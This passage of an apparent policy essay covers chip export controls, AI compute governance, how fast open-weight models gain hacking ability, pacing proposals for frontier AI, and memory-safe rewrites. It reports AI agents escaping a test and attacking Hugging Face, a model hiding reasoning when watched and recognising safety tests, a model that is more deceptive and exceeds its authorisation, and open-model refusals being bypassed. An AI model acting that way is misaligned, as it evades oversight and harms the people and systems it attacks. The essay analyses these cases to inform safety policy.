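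Banning EUV machines and limiting the best chips therefore seems to delay China the most relative to the incentive it gives Chinese firms to develop their own. A complete ban on immersion DUV machines offers a worse trade-off, though not as bad as its critics suggest. Beijing's quota already guarantees domestic toolmakers a large part of the market, so the ban would add less incentive now than it would have in 2018.

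### The satellite controls of 1999

Critics of export controls often cite the experience of American satellite makers, who sent satellites to China in the 1990s for launch on Chinese rockets. After investigations into whether two of them had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of weapons covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) in 1999. Any satellite with a listed American part then needed the State Department's permission to go to China, even if a European company had built it.

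The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without listed American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several of them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. China also developed its own large communications satellites and sold some to countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela. Industry estimates put the American share of the world satellite market above 60% in the late 1990s and between 40% and 50% a decade later. Other factors also contributed to the decline, since demand had collapsed after the telecoms boom and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Congress allowed a partial reversal in 2013, and most commercial satellites left the weapons list the next year, but the ban on exports to China remained.

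Europe could already build good satellites in 1999, whereas no company outside the Netherlands can sell an EUV machine today, which weakens the comparison with chips. Even Thales found American parts hard to avoid. It gave up its ITAR-free line in 2013 after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly told customers that some of its components were not subject to ITAR.

Alcatel's case is the closest parallel to how allies respond. The company removed American parts because using them gave Washington control over its sales. If the MATCH Act extends US rules to Dutch and Japanese machines without their governments' consent, ASML and Tokyo Electron will have the same reason to remove American parts. This would be slow and expensive for ASML, since the light source in its EUV machines comes from its American subsidiary, Cymer.

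## When the window closes for states, companies and small groups

The window closes on different dates for states, companies and small groups because only a large state would try to replace ASML, while a company buys or rents its computing power and a small group can download a model that someone else has trained.

### States with smuggled chips or stolen weights

China is unlikely to make chips in volume with its own EUV machines before the second half of the 2030s, but it already has the hardware for large training runs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025, enough for 33 clusters of 20,000. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for three months, one such cluster would complete about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes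 that a model poses a systemic risk. The smuggled chips probably have many owners, so the government would have to gather them before it could build such a cluster.

By that estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. Without them, a capability that needs most of the country's compute would have come about four months later if better algorithms cut the compute required threefold a year, and about two months later if they cut it tenfold. A capability that needs only one cluster would not have been delayed.

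A state can also skip training by stealing a finished model. An AI company's weights would tempt the hackers who broke into ASML at least as much as ASML did. The file is large but manageable. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, copying would take 13 days and the developer would have a better chance of noticing.

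Intruders sometimes get that long. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme. A thief also has good reason to hide the theft, so the window could close for one state without defenders knowing.

### Companies that rent

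Renting chips gets round export controls because the chips stay in a foreign data centre. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips can supply in about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs.

The US rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies came in November 2026, four years after the rules on chips. To apply the data-centre rules, a cloud company has to know who its customer is, but a developer can rent through an intermediary registered elsewhere.

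The number of developers who can train large models has grown since Heim's 2023 estimate. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Some of the developers are quite small by revenue. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Investors supplied much more than that, and valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026. Z.ai's models matter here because the company publishes their weights.

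### The lag of open-weight models

For actors who run somebody else's model, the window closes when an open-weight model reaches the capability, so its length depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates this lag at about four months across many kinds of test.

In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and matches each with the earliest closed models that did equally well.

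The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were easy enough for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice and 19 for a practitioner, while eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

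For the second test, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

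AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But V4-Pro's lag on the range was more than seven months, because it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them and because, when a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. A model attacking without human help needs to be able to follow a long plan, though.

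The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Since V4-Pro got less far, a better comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ.

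The study's ranges make the models look more dangerous than they are because they have no human defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the study also leaves out some of the danger, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models. Attackers can do so by improving the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and keeps it on task. Aspen Digital describes how the security engineer Niels Provos used a harness and commercially available Claude models to reproduce findings from Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic kept from general release. Better harnesses can therefore make the window close sooner, even without a new model.

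AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Results from the next two releases differed on this question.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven. A model that anyone can download can therefore sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, once someone has given it a way in.

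Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits, programs that use a software flaw to take control of a computer. ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but CAISI reports that Kimi K3 never reached the last step, running code of its own choosing on the target. The leading American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

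Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached the last step a month later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it partly to find and exploit security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). The difference is too small to show that either model is better.

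A second, internal Anthropic test used 100 tasks that require a model to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 solved 4% of them, while GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking so far, but they also found that it trailed the best models. CAISI judged it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular, a security research firm, found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra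 completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 had caught up with one of April's best models at writing exploits but was well behind the best models of August.

| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Like Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
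| | CAISI, general ability | Behind the frontier | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Like Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Like Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| | CAISI, general ability | Like GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Anthropic, ExploitBench | Like Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |
| | CAISI, hacking | Behind the frontier | About 4 months |

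The eight-month lag that CAISI gives for V4-Pro is twice Epoch AI's general figure, partly because Epoch AI's figure describes the best open-weight models and V4-Pro was the best only briefly. Most of the lags for hacking are shorter than CAISI's figure for general ability, so a government that planned its defences around a general lag could have less time than it expected to prepare for hackers.

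The warning came in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build complete exploits by itself. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar results on ExploitBench, was available by the end of August, so W was just under five months for anyone able to run it. Defences with a longer lead time could have been ready by then only if work on them had begun before the warning.

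### What a small group can run

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Ahmed also notes that GLM-5.3 needs a great deal of computing power. But a group can rent a suitable server by the hour or pay one of the many companies that host open-weight models, and AISI's cost figures show how little this costs. Control over compute still has some force in these cases because the host could watch for misuse, but it has none over a group that owns its hardware.

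Smaller versions extend the reach of such groups. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome, along with another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. Defenders already knew about both flaws, so the example applies to computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

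Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate relies on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and small models may do worse at long attacks. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured the same trend by model size, using scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models on six standard tests. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. At that pace, an equivalent of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on one gaming card after about 20 months. Developers may tune small models to well-known tests, as Puri acknowledges, in which case the size needed for real abilities is falling more slowly.

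A small group can cause some harms with models far below the frontier. Puri took past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, broke each into pieces of text, sound and pictures, and measured the computing power needed to generate each piece with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, a 2017 chip that sells second-hand, would supply more computing power than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns. One disinformation campaign, modelled on automated posts about the Brexit referendum, had only 50,000 to 100,000 messages. Puri assumes that models of this size are good enough to deceive people, and cites experiments in which listeners recognised cloned voices only about 60% of the time.

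Compute limits tight enough to prevent these harms would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Puri also measured legitimate uses, including spam filtering, call transcription and protein research, and every one needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. The compute for one typical biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

Keeping models closed would not stop every small group. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly using closed models. But a company can close the account of a customer it catches. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has only its built-in refusals to prevent misuse, and they offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple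 techniques, and Anthropic's researchers also weakened them by editing the weights, with little loss of the model's other abilities.

### Whether developers keep releasing weights

How long the next window lasts depends on decisions by a few companies, most of them Chinese. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Alibaba then withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of theirs. The companies had reason for concern, because researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

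Withholding a model's weights delays small groups more reliably than making the model worse at hacking does. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in the newsletter *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous material about hacking from a model's training data, yet the model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one leading test. Skill at ordinary programming, which no developer will remove, probably carries over to finding flaws in programs.

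There are also good reasons to keep releasing weights. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Aspen Digital concludes that restrictions on closed models become less useful as open models catch up, and that governments should focus on equipping defenders. The first point depends on open releases continuing, which has been less certain since October.

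### Closing dates by actor

One release is enough to close the window. Let T_i be the date on which developer i finishes a model with the dangerous capability, and h_i the time for which it keeps the weights private. Everyone with enough hardware can have the capability from the date

R = min(T_i + h_i),

where the minimum runs over all developers. Suppose that one company finishes such a model in May 2027 and withholds the weights for a year, while another finishes in August 2027 and releases the weights at once. R is August 2027. Chip controls that delay only the first company change nothing. If they delay the second by a year, R moves to May 2028, when the first company's weights come out, so a year's delay buys nine months.

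Heim and Pilz described access spreading from large developers to smaller companies and then to individuals, but a release of model weights gives all of them access at once. The weakest may be the first to gain from it. A criminal needs one working copy to break into an unpatched hospital network. A state that already employs skilled hackers gains little from a model no better than they are. It needs a stronger model or thousands of copies, and chip controls can still delay both.

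The table gives dates for one fixed capability, building exploits about as well as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The August 2026 dates depend on the ExploitBench comparison and would be later for long attacks on whole networks. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the model, so the rows on independent training assume 10^27 operations. They also assume H100s at 40% utilization and a compute requirement that falls between threefold and tenfold a year. The longer waits are probably underestimates, because new methods seem to help small training runs less. For a single gaming card, the earlier date comes from Epoch AI's lag figure, and the later one comes from applying Puri's rate to a model the size of Kimi K3.

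| Actor | Route | What compute control delays | Estimated closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Runs a model trained in China | The training run, and the number of copies in use | End of August 2026 at the latest |
| State with capable spies | Steals the weights | Only the number of copies in use | Unknown, possibly April 2026 |
| Company | Trains its own model on 2,000 rented chips for two months | The training run, if cloud companies refuse the customer | 2028 to 2031 |
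| Small group | Trains its own model on eight chips for two months | The training run, by keeping larger clusters out of reach | 2031 to 2036 |
| Company or small group | Runs open weights on rented servers | The original developer's training run, and use on a large scale | End of August 2026 |
| Small group | Runs a smaller open-weight model on one gaming card | Only the original developer's training run | Late 2026 to spring 2028 |

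## What extra time would do for alignment

Loss of control would probably begin inside the companies with the most chips, so gaining time for alignment means slowing the leading developers by law, agreement or persuasion.

Being late with alignment is also more dangerous than being late with defenses against misuse. After an attack on one hospital network, other hospitals can repair the same flaw, so even a society that prepares too slowly can learn from each attack. People can learn from misaligned AI in the same way while it is weaker than its overseers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they hurt nobody, and OpenAI afterwards rebuilt its containment. But a system that could stop people from correcting it or switching it off might leave them no chance to try again.

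In the condition W ≥ D, the window W now ends when a leading developer trains such a system, and D is the time researchers need to make it safe and check that it is. A half-finished defence is much less useful here than in a hospital network, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need enough time at each stage of AI development. Every gap between one generation of models and the next has to be at least as long as the time it takes to make the next generation safe. AI that speeds up AI research shortens all of these gaps, while a single pause lengthens only one, unless researchers learn something during the pause that also helps later.

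### A halt, a request and a slowdown

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) propose the longest of the proposed delays. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it on demand. Governments would later use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field had justified confidence that it could continue without catastrophe. They think gaining that confidence could take decades of research.

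Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three alternatives: a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation like today's, and a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control as low under the Halt, medium under the stand-off and high under the other two. These ratings are their own judgement, and they concede that a Halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy.

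Much of the enforcement would rely on chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines hardware limits on the size of training runs, a registry that tracks chips from factory to user, and controls on chip production. It mentions 10^25 operations as a possible ceiling, which regulators would lower whenever a developer matched earlier performance with less compute.

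Over decades, that ceiling would become very hard to enforce. If the compute requirement kept falling threefold a year, a ceiling of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^20 after ten years to block the same capability. One Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its full speed can do that many operations in five days. The requirement would probably fall more slowly during a Halt, because researchers could not run the large experiments that reveal the best methods. But a decades-long Halt would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms. Barnett and Scher list finding levers other than compute as an open question.

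*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies, asks for much less. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work, which would be something like the Off Switch without a commitment to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The statement also names no compute measure.

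In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment.

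Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Under his plan, chip controls would protect the American lead in the meantime. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

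Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap the compute of American companies. His chip controls would hold China back so that American companies could slow down, whereas those in the MIRI plan would bind everyone.

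### How much delay these measures would cause

A year or two is longer than the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. The article concludes that limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

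That conclusion applies to a slowdown. During a complete stop, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models and might catch up in just over six months. A two-year stop would therefore need China's agreement. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes AI Futures Project's plan to seek that agreement for a joint pause of a couple of years. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed interested in September. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because China would catch up, and Beijing called the proposals fearmongering.

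The measures Amodei favours would delay AI by much less than a year. His second essay proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of AI Futures Project estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects that to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime.

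These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland calls his assumptions about the waiting period generous. He sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would limit experiments, whereas a company that delays one training run can use its chips for other research.

### What researchers could do with a year

Some safety work takes only months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had disconnected the clusters that train its frontier models from the live internet and was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools. These measures contain a misaligned model but don't correct it, and OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

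AI can also do some of the alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of failure, including deception. AI agents proposed new training methods and data for a finished model. Their proposals had to improve the model's results on several public safety tests at once while preserving most of its general ability.

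The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used, to audits of longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents experienced researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, which suggests that the number of human experts may not be what limits research on this kind of problem.

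As the paper's title indicates, the failures were well characterised, meaning researchers already knew what to look for and had tests that measured it. The result doesn't show that agents can find an unknown failure, or correct one in a model that hides it. A larger model also can't necessarily outwit its overseers.

Hidden failures are already a practical problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised safety tests about half the time. It also wrote a much shorter chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, when testers told it that someone was reading it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, automated researchers could keep improving its scores without making it safer. Extra time would therefore help most if researchers used it to develop better ways of finding failures.

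Automated research could also shorten the window. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and the development of stronger models, D and G both halve, and alignment researchers gain nothing. They fall behind if part of their work, such as checking the agents' results, still proceeds at human speed. Amodei's waiting period would give them an advantage because it exempts safety work, so they could use a new model two or three months before the people building its successor. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also suggest encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

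### Safety cases for training runs

A year's delay helps only if developers do the safety work before they train the next model. One way to ensure this is a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already require them in some hazardous industries. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for applying safety cases to training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

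The guidelines address three questions about a training run:

- Does the training itself encourage bad behaviour? Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and should track how often a model recognises a test.
- Could the model get out? Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, to find gaps.
- Would anyone notice if something went wrong? A live monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically, and developers should keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.

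OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases. Outside reaction to the September guidelines was cautiously favourable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be far better than current practice.

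The same post describes OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. So a newer model can be less aligned than the one before it. A review with the power to stop a release can catch this, at least when the model doesn't hide the problem.

Proving that a very capable model is safe would be much harder. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers the risk of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even on very optimistic assumptions, a developer would need evidence 13 times more likely to appear if the model were safe than if it were dangerous, just to bring the existential risk down to 0.25%. By Bayes' rule, this implies a starting risk of about 3%. Earlier AI systems might produce this evidence,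 but the developer would then have to show that those systems had not sabotaged it.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability that would rise as safeguards improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help set common benchmarks. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would not need lowering each time algorithms improved. But regulators can't measure perplexity until there is a model to test, while they can count a developer's chips before training begins.

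### Whether current models are enough to study

The main objection to a halt is that alignment researchers need the models it would prevent. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research.

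Holden Karnofsky had already argued in *We're not ready* (2023) that researchers could learn a huge amount from the models of the time. Both men can be partly right. Researchers in 2023 could have studied how models represent information or respond to training, but they could not have observed a thousand agents coordinating an attack, or a model like Astra that often recognises safety tests. Developers discovered those problems by building stronger models, which supports the objection to an early halt.

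The objection is weaker in 2026 because developers have found these failures but not yet fixed them. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers could keep studying today's models if companies stopped building stronger ones. A year or two would give researchers time to work on deception and test recognition in those models. A halt of several decades is harder to justify on this ground, since researchers would eventually learn less from the same models, and later systems may fail in ways that present ones don't. Karnofsky's own proposal allows for this, since he suggests that developers might alternate pauses with small increases in scale, perhaps for decades, and move on only when the next step carries negligible catastrophic risk.

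The form of compute control determines whether alignment researchers can use the time. A cap on the size of each training run would let them keep using, retraining and examining existing models. Buterin's emergency pause would take away most of their computing power along with everyone else's. Barnett and Scher's Halt covers both the development and deployment of frontier systems, so it would need an exception for researchers studying the strongest existing models.

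Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much certainty to demand. Amodei wants to use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland wants high confidence before anyone builds superintelligent AI, and thinks that will take many years even with AI's help. The automated-research study makes quick progress on known failures more plausible, but it is no evidence that anyone could meet Lifland's standard within two years.

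## Rewriting old software in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, a large class of software flaws. This makes the standard for safety clearer than it is for very capable AI models, where researchers don't yet know what evidence would show that a model is safe. The obstacles are how much old code is written in C and C++, which lack this protection, and how long it takes to install replacements on the machines that run it.

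### A write past the end of a buffer

Suppose a C program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for a user's name. The next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with zero meaning no. If the program copies in a nine-character name without checking its length, the ninth character overwrites that byte and the user becomes an administrator. In more elaborate attacks, the extra characters replace the address of the code the program will run next, and the attacker takes over the program.

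Rust tracks the buffer's length and checks writes against it. If the compiler can't rule out a bad write in advance, the program stops before writing the ninth character. The crash can still interrupt a service, but the administrator byte doesn't change.

Rust's ownership rules prevent a related error called use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, even though that memory may now hold something else. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed reference could outlast the data.

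Some jobs, such as calling a C library or controlling hardware, need operations the compiler can't check. Programmers put these inside blocks marked "unsafe" and are responsible for checking them themselves. A mistake there can cause undefined behaviour, meaning the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does.

### What happened in Android

Memory errors account for around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The software engineer Alex Gaynor, quoted in Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*, gives a figure of "at least 65%" for very large programs.

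Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code in 2019. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that Android had 223 memory vulnerabilities that year and fewer than 50 in 2024, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

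Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust figure rests on a single case, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained 100 more flaws, it would still have about one-fiftieth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

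The one case was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it unexploitable anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that turn an overflow into a crash. Allocators like this also protect C and C++ programs, so they are a useful stopgap where a rewrite will take years.

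Google achieved most of its gain by writing new code in memory-safe languages rather than translating old code. Vulnerabilities in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, so a wholesale rewrite could replace well-tested code with code that nobody has used before. This was a good reason to leave stable libraries alone when only skilled people could search for vulnerabilities, but it is weaker now that AI models can cheaply search for the ones people missed.

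### From C to Rust, step by step

The simplest converters translate each C statement into its nearest Rust equivalent. C pointers don't record how long a buffer is or which part of the program should free it, so the converter can't provide the information Rust's rules require. It leaves the pointers inside unsafe blocks. The translated program compiles and behaves like the original, including its memory errors.

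Somebody then has to rewrite the code as a Rust programmer would have written it, by working out which part of the program owns each piece of data and how long that data must last. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* says that no universal rule-based tool for translating C into safe Rust exists yet, so Intel's tool uses a language model for this step. The tool aims for safe and correct code first and leaves elegance for later.

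TRACTOR, a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funds work on automatically translating old C code into Rust. DARPA's *TRACTOR* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. This is not yet a measured success rate, so it is little help in estimating how long translation will take.

Academic translation systems have moved from single functions to whole code repositories. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) describes a system that finds the other definitions each C function relies on, maps them to Rust, and gives them to a model along with the function. The system then returns the compiler's error messages to the model so it can fix the translation. Its developers also trained the model with rewards based on compiler feedback, and report that more of its translations compile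 and work correctly than those of earlier systems. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) works from a specification of what the program should do. Translations can also lose speed, which *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) addresses, and users are unlikely to adopt a slow replacement.

A translation that compiles can still do the wrong thing. In differential testing, engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but they can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 500 years.

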